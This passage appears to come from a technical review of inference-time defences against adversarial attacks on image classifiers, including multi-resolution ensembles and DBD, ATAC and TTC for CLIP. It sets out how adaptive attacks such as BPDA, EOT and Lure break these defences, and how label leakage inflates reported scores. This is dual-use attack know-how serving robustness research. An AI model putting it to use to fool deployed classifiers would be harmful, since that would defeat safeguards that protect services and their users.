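The objection therefore undermines the description of this defence as "free", but not the claim that it avoids adversarial training. To measure how much adversarial training would add, Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned the same classifier on denoised pictures, using either ordinary random noise or their adversarially chosen noise. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version certified the same share of pictures as the random-noise version at radius 0.25, but 5.8 percentage points more at both 0.5 and 0.75, and 3.8 points more at 1.0.

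## Combining noisy copies of an image at several resolutions

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture one at a time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, instead gave a network several noisy copies at once, each at a different resolution, and chose the label by a vote among the predictions of the network's layers. Without adversarial training, they reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, above the record, for perturbations of up to 8/255. An adaptive attack later reduced the robust accuracy of a version of the defence to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

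### How the defence works

The design imitates human sight. Because the eye is always moving slightly, people judge an object from a stream of different views, not from one still frame. Fort and Lakshminarayanan prepare each 32 × 32 picture as follows:

1. They make four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and enlarge them all back to full size.
2. They add random noise to each version, shift it by up to three pixels and slightly change its contrast and colour.
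3. They stack the four versions into one input with twelve colour channels instead of the usual three.

A fine-grained perturbation mostly averages out in the coarsest version, where each pixel summarizes a block of about 64 original pixels. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one part of the paper and 0.2 in another, which are three and six times the usual attack budget.

The vote also relies on the same attack affecting a network's layers differently. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer of a ResNet-152, a standard convolutional network. When they attacked the network's final output, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the right label. Attacking one layer's classifier reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero but had much less effect on those at distant layers.

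An average of the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combine them with a method they call CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. Give each class its k-th highest remaining score, with k equal to 2 or 3, and predict the class that comes out on top.

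For separate networks of equal quality, the last step uses the median instead. Suppose one of three networks has been fooled and scores "cat" 20 points above "frog", while the other two score "frog" 2 points above "cat". On average, "cat" wins by 5.3 points. After the first step of CrossMax, "cat" has scores of 0, −2 and −2, and "frog" has −20, 0 and 0. The second step changes nothing because both classes have a top score of 0. The median is −2 for "cat" and 0 for "frog", so "frog" wins.

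The noise, shifts and vote all act at inference, but a developer can't add them to a finished classifier without further training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the first and last layers of a ResNet-152, fine-tuned the whole network on the stacked pictures, then froze it and trained the linear classifiers. None of this training used attacks, so the defence is a test of whether adversarial training can be replaced, though by a method that changes both training and inference.

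During fine-tuning, networks trained at a high learning rate could reach good clean accuracy but had little robustness, and robust accuracy peaked early and then fell.

### The claimed scores

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models. They also repeated the fine-tuning with light adversarial training, using one-step FGSM pictures. These are their robust accuracies at 8/255:

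| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked input only | 41.44% | 46.88% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
| With a vote over layers | 53.12% | 67.94% | 46.29% | 47.85% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.88% | 78.13% | 48.16% | 51.28% |
| Best earlier adversarially trained network | – | 73.71% | – | 42.67% |

The three combined networks had a clean accuracy of 90.20% on CIFAR-10 and 67.71% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

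These scores depend on how one counts images that the defence labels differently from run to run. The same tables list lower accuracies after each of AutoAttack's two component attacks, probably because AutoAttack counts an image as broken after one wrong answer, while the headline scores come from running the attacked images through the network again with new random draws. By the lower count, the three networks score 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 72.65% and 43.04% with it. Three of these four figures are below the earlier records, and the fourth is ahead by less than half a point.

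The CIFAR-10 tests also used only 128 pictures, so the 71.88% has a standard error of about four points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan say the results needed no extra data, although the ResNet-152 was pretrained on ImageNet. To check whether pretraining explained the robustness, they trained a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alone, using Mixup. It scored 64.06%, or 44.53% by the lower count.

### Attacks that people can recognize

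Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on their network often looked like the target class. An attack meant to get a photograph of a pear classified as "apple" added an edge down the middle that turned the pear into two apples. Others turned a cloud into a snowy mountain by adding a dark outline, and an elephant into a dinosaur by recolouring it green. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget.

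They also started from a plain grey picture and followed the gradient towards each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, which produced recognizable pictures. The same procedure produced noise on an ordinary ResNet-152 and suggestive patterns on the best adversarially trained network of the time.

From this they proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people. If that were true, the pictures would be evidence of robustness that didn't depend on AutoAttack.

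### Signs of a poor gradient

CrossMax takes each class's final score from one layer's ranking at a time, so the gradient mostly helps an attacker fool that layer. After the attacker takes a small step, the score may come from another layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, because it should force an attacker to fool many layers at once, but it could also obfuscate the gradient.

To test whether CrossMax was hiding the gradient, they replaced its last step with a plain average. On a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if CrossMax had been hiding the gradient. This evidence is weak, because the drop of 19 points is a third of the score, and both versions kept the random noise and the adversarial training. A more direct test would compute the attack on a network with a simpler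 vote, then test the resulting images on the full defence.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) concluded that the randomness and the vote together obfuscated the gradient. They supported this with plots of how the loss changes around an image and with a unit test for attacks, which checks whether an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. An adequate attack should pass almost every time, but the pass rate was 60%.

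Their adaptive attack used only existing techniques. It left out CrossMax when computing gradients and used EOT to average the gradients over random draws. In their corrected results, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

An ordinary network would score zero, so some robustness remains. On CIFAR-10, though, 11% is about the accuracy of random guessing. The 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above random guessing but only about a third of the 42.67% that adversarial training had reached.

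### The error in the first attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its attack exceeded the perturbation limit. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. In Fort's example, an image changed by 83/255 is visibly damaged.

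Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The team published corrected results in February 2025 and added three researchers, including Croce and Hein.

Fort also objected that the attacked model was a demonstration version from a public notebook, weaker than the one in the original paper. Fort attacked a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, while keeping to the budget. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under this attack was above 20%, a result Fort called preliminary. That is less than half of the original 48%, and it comes from the defence's inventor, who had reason to want a high figure. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the three-network version that scored 72%, or any further test since the correction.

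The other objection was that some successful attacks should not count as failures. Fort showed an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, two pictures that had fooled the model within the 8/255 budget and a short list of possible labels. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea.

Two chosen pictures can't show how often this happens. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 28% of the pictures that fooled their network to be invalid. If the same share applied to Fort's model, excluding the invalid pictures would raise its accuracy from 20% to about 26%. The share could be higher for small CIFAR-100 pictures, where many classes look alike, but it would have to be much higher to raise accuracy to the claimed 48%.

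Boytsov (2025) found that AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of other randomized ensembles by even more. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble built on an adversarially trained network scored 90.8% under the full AutoAttack, which is at the predicted ceiling of about 90%, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Ensembles built without adversarial training still came close to the best AutoAttack scores but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attack.

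### Are interpretable gradients evidence of robustness?

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Adversarially trained networks have these gradients, which ordinary networks generally lack. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomized smoothing, so they don't require adversarial training.

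That robust networks have aligned gradients doesn't mean that networks with aligned gradients are robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks for alignment directly, without showing them any attacked pictures. They minimized

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σₖ (1 − cos(∇ₓfₖ(x), gₖ(x)))

Here fₖ is the network's output for class k, and gₖ is a direction that should make the picture look more like that class. In the best version, gₖ came from a diffusion model. The second term is small when the two directions agree.

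On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 23.97% under AutoAttack, compared with zero after ordinary training and 37.59% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 8.24%, compared with 14.63% after adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it beat adversarial training by 43.53% to 28.30% at 4/255. Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust. These networks have no random steps, so their AutoAttack scores are more trustworthy than those of the multi-resolution defence.

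Aligned gradients are therefore some evidence of robustness, but a poor guide to how much. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They picture natural images as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A gradient is well aligned if little of it points off this surface:

‖∇f − ∇f_on‖² / ‖∇f‖² ≤ ρ

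where ∇f_on is the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. They prove that this is equivalent to the network being less sensitive to tiny random changes off the surface than to such changes in general. But ρ is a ratio. A small ρ doesn't limit how steep the gradient is or how close the picture is to another class, and those determine whether a change of 8/255 can alter the label. The proof also covers random noise of vanishing size, not an attacker's choice of direction. Srinivas and colleagues accordingly identify a regime of weak robustness alongside stronger ones, and they found the same pattern in networks trained with noise or with a penalty on large gradients.

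The way gradients are computed through the multi-resolution defence also makes attacks on it recognizable. The gradient through the four versions of the picture is the sum of a coarse pattern from the 4 × 4 version, finer patterns from the next two and a full-resolution pattern from the last. The attack therefore combines broad shapes with fine detail, as natural pictures do, even if the network is fragile.

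Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments support this explanation. They attacked seven ImageNet classifiers together, with added noise and shifts, and wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. The attacks produced recognizable pictures of the target classes, although nobody had trained the classifiers to be robust. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, extended this method to generate natural-looking pictures from ordinary CLIP models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique to study what a model has learned, because optimizing pixels directly can find patterns that exploit the model's quirks instead of real visual content. An attacker can still use those patterns, even though the multi-resolution attacks look recognizable.

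## Counterattack perturbations for CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, is too expensive for most developers to retrain, so researchers have looked for ways to defend it at inference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* that Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD) achieved 93.8% accuracy on attacked pictures and 67.8% on clean ones. When they adapted their attack to the defence, accuracy on one test set fell to 1.29%.

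### How CLIP classifies pictures

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify a picture, a developer writes a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a frog", and CLIP picks the label whose text is most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training pictures for the labels. The probability of label c is

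p_c = exp(cos(f, g_c)/t) / Σₖ exp(cos(f, gₖ)/t)

Here f is the picture's embedding, g_c is the embedding of the text for label c, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The constant t is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the probabilities a lot. If a picture's similarity is 0.28 to "frog" and 0.25 to "cat", the probability of "frog" is e³, or about 20, times that of "cat".

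An attacker therefore only needs to move the embedding slightly. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.51% to 2.70%.

### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

The usual remedy is to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked pictures from one dataset and hope that the robustness carries over to others. TeCoA, a method from 2022, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with the correct text. PMG-AFT adds the original CLIP as a guide, and FARE uses no labels, trying instead to preserve the original embeddings. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with each method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and tested the results on the same 16 datasets:

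| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| Fine-tuned without attacks | 55.80% | 2.91% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% |

TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 21 points, of which fine-tuning without attacks accounts for about six. Clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86% on TinyImageNet, the training set, but fell from 83.88% to 29.98% on Food101, a set of food photographs, so the encoder had adapted to its training pictures and lost accuracy on others. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that a version of TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 32.8% across ten datasets, compared with 63.7% for the original CLIP.

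This is a bigger sacrifice than in the earlier CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons, and it removes much of the reason for using CLIP, which is that one model can handle many tasks.

### Test-time counterattacks

Xing and colleagues' alternative, test-time counterattacks (TTC), changes each incoming picture instead of CLIP's weights, moving the picture's embedding as far as possible from its starting point. Zhang and Xu's targeted variant similarly pushed pictures away from the network's current prediction, which caused many mistakes on clean pictures. TTC tries to avoid such mistakes by first checking whether a picture seems to have been attacked.

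The check relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability. When they added a little random noise n, the embeddings of attacked pictures moved less than those of clean ones. They measured the movement as

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The defence then works as follows:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and computes τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the picture as clean and classifies the noisy version.
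3. Otherwise, it starts from that noise and takes several PGD steps that increase the distance between the new embedding and the original one, without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255.
4. It averages the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classifies the picture with this average added.

With two steps, the last perturbation gets 87% of the weight. The developer has to choose the number of steps in advance, although the best number depends on the attack. Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks of 1/255 and five against attacks of 4/255.

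At 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on attacked pictures to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Versions of Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer adapted for CLIP scored 13.81% and 12.01%. At 4/255, TTC scored 20.63%, and the extra steps reduced its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 49.39% to 34.00%, compared with 59.69% for CLIP alone. Raising the threshold for τ from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy on attacked pictures at 1/255 to 44.52% but lowered clean accuracy to 47.75%.

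### Prompt tuning and adaptive noise

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, changed the text instead of the picture. Their method makes many randomly altered views of the picture and keeps those with the lowest entropy, which means the ones on which CLIP is least undecided. It then adjusts the text prompts to lower the entropy further. Earlier methods lowered the entropy H of the average prediction p̄, which splits into two parts:

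H(p̄) = average over views of [ H(p_b) + KL(p_b ‖ p̄) ]

The second part pulls every view's prediction p_b towards the average. If the attacked original has distorted that average, this pulls the other views towards the mistake, so R-TPT drops this part. The final answer is a weighted vote that favours views whose embeddings are close to those of other views. The attacked original usually gets a weight near zero.

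Most of the benefit seems to come from the views. Across eight datasets, a simple ensemble scored 41.3% on attacked pictures, compared with 45.8% for R-TPT and 2.4% for CLIP alone. Two papers build on R-TPT. *SS-TPT* (2026) estimates each view's quality to guide both the tuning and the final answer. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose views, and reports accuracy five points higher than R-TPT's on attacked pictures with one version of CLIP.

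*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps TTC's counterattack but changes the check for attacked pictures. It compares how far a picture's embedding moves under weak noise (4/255) and strong noise (32/255), because the difference was larger for attacked pictures. It also sets the noise strength for each picture and averages over flipped and cropped versions. Its accuracy was 56.86% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 60.52% on clean pictures.

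In the same test TTC scored 6.89%, although the attack again did not account for the defence. The cause may be TTC's check, since images attacked with AutoAttack apparently lack the false stability it is meant to detect. When Deng and colleagues used this check in their own method, the method scored 46.72% under PGD but 10.38% under AutoAttack.

### Correcting the embedding directly

DBD and a similar method called ATAC change neither the picture nor the text. They work out how an attack has moved the picture's embedding and try to move it back. DBD does this in six steps:

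1. It makes 31 altered copies of the picture: 16 with random cropping, resizing and flipping, six with added noise, three with fewer colour levels, three with JPEG compression and three with blurring.
2. It computes the embedding of every copy and keeps the 16 with the lowest entropy.
3. It computes the shift from the original embedding to each of these 16, and averages the shifts.
4. It measures how well the individual shifts agree with the average. This directional bias score is their mean cosine similarity to it.
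5. If the score is 0.8 or less, it treats the picture as clean and uses the average embedding of the copies.
6. If the score is higher, it treats the picture as attacked and moves the embedding 2.5 times as far in the same direction.

In symbols, the corrected embedding is

f̂ = f₀ + λ · d̄, where λ = 1 or 2.5

f₀ is the original embedding and d̄ is the average shift. For a clean picture, the copies' embeddings scatter in different directions. For an attacked picture, they tend to shift the same way, because the alterations partly undo the attack. On pictures attacked with 100 steps of PGD, the average shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the direction of the clean picture's embedding.

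DBD's accuracy on attacked pictures comes mostly from the larger push. Averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, this accuracy was 34.8% when DBD used the copies' average embedding and 92.1% when it pushed 2.5 times as far for every picture. Using the score to decide when to push lowered this to 91.7% but raised accuracy on clean pictures from 58.9% to 61.2%.

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) used only five copies, one flipped and four rotated, and a push of seven times the average shift. The printed formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake. At 4/255, ATAC scored 80.94% on attacked pictures and 60.20% on clean ones across 13 datasets. It took about five times as long as CLIP alone, while R-TPT took about 250 times as long.

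### How an attack can leak the label

DBD's 93.8% is an average over ten datasets at a budget of 4/255, using ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP. As with the anomaly in the 2021 results, this can't be the true robust accuracy, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which was 67.8%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, DBD correctly classified 44.9% of clean images and 93.3% of attacked ones.

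PGD uses the correct label to compute its gradient. Each step moves the picture away from the correct class, so anyone who can work out the attack's direction can reverse it to find that class. Suppose an attack moves an embedding ten units away from the correct class, and the altered copies undo six. DBD multiplies those six by 2.5 and moves the embedding back 15 units, which leaves it five units closer to the correct class than the clean picture's embedding was.

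Those extra units can correct a mistake that CLIP made on the clean picture. Of the Caltech101 pictures (everyday objects and animals) that CLIP misclassified before the attack, DBD labelled 95.83% correctly after it. The share was between 84.60% and 93.08% on four other datasets. A real attacker has no reason to alter a picture that CLIP already misclassifies, especially in a way that helps the defence.

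Su and Balogh noticed the same effect and varied the attack to see how much ATAC depended on it. ATAC's average clean accuracy on the six datasets in this test was 58.1%.

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD, stopped at CLIP's first mistake | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Moving the embedding without using a label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
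| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

A budget of 127.5/255 is enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, so ATAC's 88.74% shows only that PGD failed to find effective perturbations within that budget. The last two attacks, which don't use the correct label, reduced ATAC's accuracy to less than half of the 81.36%, though it stayed well above CLIP's.

Liu and colleagues also repeated their attack using CLIP's own prediction for the clean picture instead of the correct label. DBD then scored 66.8% across six datasets, slightly below CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. They give the budget for this test as 4/255 in the main text but 1/255 in the appendix.

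This version no longer leaks the correct label for pictures that CLIP gets wrong. It still leaks CLIP's original prediction, because the attack moves the embedding directly away from that prediction and DBD moves the embedding back. The 66.8% is a plausible measure of how well DBD repairs pictures from an attacker who ignores DBD, but it is little evidence of how well DBD works against any other attacker.

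DBD scored 69.8% under AutoAttack on the same six datasets, again above CLIP's clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for the directional bias score from 0.8 to 0.6 for this test, but a developer would have to choose one threshold without knowing which attack to expect.

### Adaptive attacks on the complete defences

The attacks described so far targeted CLIP alone. Liu and colleagues also attacked the whole of DBD on Caltech101, using BPDA and EOT. Su and Balogh attacked the whole of ATAC and TTC on six datasets, using a method they called Lure, which makes the defence more likely to apply its correction while steering the corrected result towards a wrong prediction.

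| Defence | Test | Attack on CLIP alone | Attack on the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD, ResNet-50 | Caltech101, 1/255 | 98.7% | 50.79% |
| DBD, ViT-B/16 | Caltech101, 4/255 | 99.4% | 1.29% |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 76.67% | 7.21% |
| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 16.46% | 1.28% |

Undefended CLIP correctly classified 81.05% of the attacked pictures on which DBD scored 1.29%. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the attack had overfitted to the defence. But an attacker on a service that uses DBD only needs to fool DBD, and most of these pictures are adversarial examples only because of the defence. The attacker can use any picture that works, so adding DBD gave almost no protection at 4/255.

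The 50.79% at 1/255 is a more substantial result, although that attack used only ten steps, compared with 100 at 4/255. TeCoA scored 64.1% on the same dataset with the same type of network, budget and number of steps. DBD had higher clean accuracy, at 90.1% compared with TeCoA's 78.2%.

Adaptive attacks work on these defences because an attacker can design a perturbation to survive the alterations. ATAC scored 2.74% even under an ordinary attack when it used colour changes instead of flips and rotations, so its success depends on alterations that disrupt the perturbation. Su and Balogh suspect that Lure finds perturbations that flips and rotations disrupt less. They present the longer attack time as an advantage over TTC, but Lure took 0.65 seconds per picture, which would hardly deter an attacker. Lure also ran for only ten steps, and more steps might reduce the 7.21% further.

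Only the TTC result in the table comes from researchers who didn't invent the defence they tested, though they had a competing one. Xing and colleagues had described an adaptive attack on TTC but gave no results for it. Su and Balogh limited TTC's counterattack to 2/255 instead of the usual 4/255, which may have made TTC easier to break. No independent adaptive test of DBD appears to have been published in 2026.

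A defence that averages over altered copies of an image can do better if the model is already robust. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shifted each image by a few pixels in different directions, aligned the resulting features and averaged them. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attack accounted for every shift, accuracy was 52.39%. Under AutoAttack, which did not account for the defence, accuracy rose from 44.11% to 49.78%. They give no adaptive AutoAttack score, so the real gain is probably smaller than 5.7 percentage points.

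### Unequal attacks in the comparisons

The difference between the two kinds of attack also affects the comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of the model in use but no knowledge of any step added at inference. The attacker therefore knew all of the adversarially trained system (TeCoA, 26.54%) but only part of the system defended at inference (TTC, 39.17%), as in Zhang and Xu's comparison.

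Liu and colleagues' comparison seems to have the same problem. At 4/255 they list 91.3% for DBD and 11.4% for TeCoA, both with ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that divides pictures into coarser patches. They say they computed the attacks on the original CLIP, but TeCoA's low score suggests that they attacked TeCoA's fine-tuned network directly. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network usually do much less damage to an adversarially trained one.

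### Detecting the attack instead

Liu and colleagues reply that adaptive attacks on DBD remain detectable. In the test where accuracy fell to 1.29%, about 81% of the attacked pictures still had a directional bias score above 0.8. The attack had changed the direction of the shift, but that direction was still consistent across the copies. A developer could therefore refuse to classify pictures with high scores.

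Even so, about 19% of the attacked pictures would get past this detector, and nearly all of those would receive the wrong label. The developer would also have to refuse any clean pictures with high scores. More importantly, the attacker had no reason to lower the score, because DBD classifies high-scoring pictures instead of rejecting them. Liu and colleagues report no attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

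Su and Balogh tried something close to this on ATAC, which uses almost the same score. Their second attack, Avoid, raises CLIP's loss while lowering the score, so that ATAC doesn't apply its correction. Avoid reduced accuracy from 76.67% to 24.25%, but it was weaker than Lure because raising the loss tends to make the copies' shifts more consistent, which makes the score harder to lower. They don't say how many pictures fell below the threshold, but many of Avoid's successes were probably pictures that ATAC failed to flag, because Avoid tries to fool only the uncorrected model.

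This suggests that detection would make an attack harder but not prevent it. In theory, building a detector that withstands adaptive attacks is about as hard as building a robust classifier.

### Can the defence stay secret?

Sheng et al. and Liu et al. justify their tests by arguing that CLIP's weights are public, while a company can keep its defence private. This is reasonable for some attackers. Someone who posts altered pictures online to get past many unknown CLIP-based filters may well compute the attack on plain CLIP, and DBD could then stop most of the pictures.

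The argument is weaker when an attacker can send pictures to the service and see the labels it returns. If the service correctly labels pictures that fool CLIP, it probably has a defence. Different labels for the same picture would suggest a random step. The attacker could also take pictures that CLIP gets wrong and run PGD on them with the correct label. If the service now gets most of them right, it probably uses something like DBD or ATAC. Response times could also help identify the defence, since DBD took 0.025 seconds per picture in one test and R-TPT took 0.181.

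An attacker may not need to identify the defence, because black-box attacks such as Square and RayS require only the service's outputs. Liu and colleagues included Square in their tests, but according to their stated setup, they computed every attack on CLIP alone, without the defence. A fair test of a secret defence would run black-box attacks on the defended system.

Once an attacker suspects a particular defence, much of the remaining work is programming. The code for TTC, R-TPT and DBD is public, and the attack that broke DBD combined two techniques from 2018. In the first tests on *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents given a defence's paper and code broke most of the defences written as teaching exercises but only a small share of those in researchers' own code. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so an attacker now needs less expertise to try attacking every published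 defence that a service might be using.

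## Where the robustness of an inference-time defence comes from

Zhang and Xu claim that adversarial training could be unnecessary if the defender applies "proper" perturbations. Such perturbations exist wherever a robust classifier does, even though many defences fail under adaptive attack. But a rule that reliably finds them has to make the same decisions as a robust classifier, so a developer still needs a source of that robustness.

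### When a correct perturbation exists

Write d(x) for the change that a defence adds to an incoming picture x. The defended system is

F(x) = f(x + d(x))

If F gives the correct label y to every picture x′ within the attacker's budget of a clean picture, then F is by definition robust on the clean picture, however it works internally. If this holds for most clean pictures, F is a robust classifier, and any limit on robust classifiers also applies to F. This includes random defences, because the average over all draws, which Hill and colleagues treat as the real classifier, is a fixed function of the picture.

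The argument also works in reverse. Take any robust classifier g, and suppose that a change of size μ or less can steer f from any picture to any label. Ordinary networks come close to meeting this condition, since targeted attacks on them nearly always succeed. The defender can then choose

d(x) = any change of size μ or less for which f(x + d(x)) = g(x)

With this choice, F(x) = g(x) for every picture, so F has the same clean and robust accuracy as g. If g were the record CIFAR-10 network, the defended ordinary network would also score 73.71%. In one sense Zhang and Xu were right, because f needs no adversarial training.

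But the defender has to know g(x) to choose d(x) and could have returned g(x) directly, so f contributes nothing. It could even be a network trained on random labels, as long as small changes to its input can make it output each label.

For a real defence, we should therefore ask what d has learned that f has not. DiffPure's denoiser has learned what clean photographs look like, which may explain some of its robustness. Zhang and Xu's method computes d from the gradients of f alone, so it lacks this source of robustness.

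The two-class linear classifier shows why this can be too little. In the earlier example, an attacker could move the score by 4.8. Suppose clean pictures of one class score +2 and those of the other score −2. The attacker can then lower a +2 picture to exactly −2. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a defence that uses only f's score and gradient can't distinguish this picture from a clean picture of the other class, and it will get at least one of them wrong. To tell them apart, it would need other information from the picture.

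This doesn't prove that Zhang and Xu's approach must fail, because a deep network's gradients vary from picture to picture and could contain more information than its scores. However, Hedge Defense also relied on the network's own gradients, and it left an ordinary network with no robustness to PGD.

If the robust decision comes from d, an attacker will try to fool d. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the failure of earlier preprocessing defences partly to their training. The preprocessing models were trained to remove attacks computed without regard to them, so they never learned to resist attacks on themselves. The paper proposes training the preprocessing model on attacks against the whole system, which leaves the classifier unchanged but still requires adversarial training.

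### Detecting attacks and classifying attacked pictures

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that refusing to classify suspicious pictures is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computation time doesn't matter.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to label a picture. It is robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the clean version correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

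1. Run the detector on the incoming picture and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the incoming picture for another picture that it accepts, and return that picture's label.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has changed a picture by up to 4/255. The detector accepts the clean picture, which is within 4/255 of the incoming one, so the search will find at least one accepted picture. Any picture it finds is within 4/255 of the incoming picture, and so within 8/255 of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance, so it gives the right label to any picture it accepts there.

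The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The second step of this procedure is a defensive perturbation, since it changes the input image to a nearby one that the classifier labels correctly. All of the robustness comes from the detector, which determines which images this step may change the input to.

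Nobody has an efficient way to do the search for a neural network, so the result doesn't give developers a usable classifier, and detection could still be easier in practice. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than of computation. If so, a slow classifier that was far more robust than the best existing ones would still be a breakthrough.

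The reduction also works from classifiers to detectors. A detector can refuse any picture if the classifier gives a different label to another picture within ε/2 of it. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, the detector is robust at ε, but its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. A detector built from a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be robust on 70% of pictures at 16/255 and could fail on the other 30% even without an attack.

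Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best adversarially trained network scored 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, so the 12 claims were more likely overestimates than real advances.

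Certified results fit the factor of two much better. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### Correcting an answer or flagging it

Tramèr's reduction covers small changes to the input and does not account for computation time. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) allowed the attacker to submit any input and limited all parties' computation.

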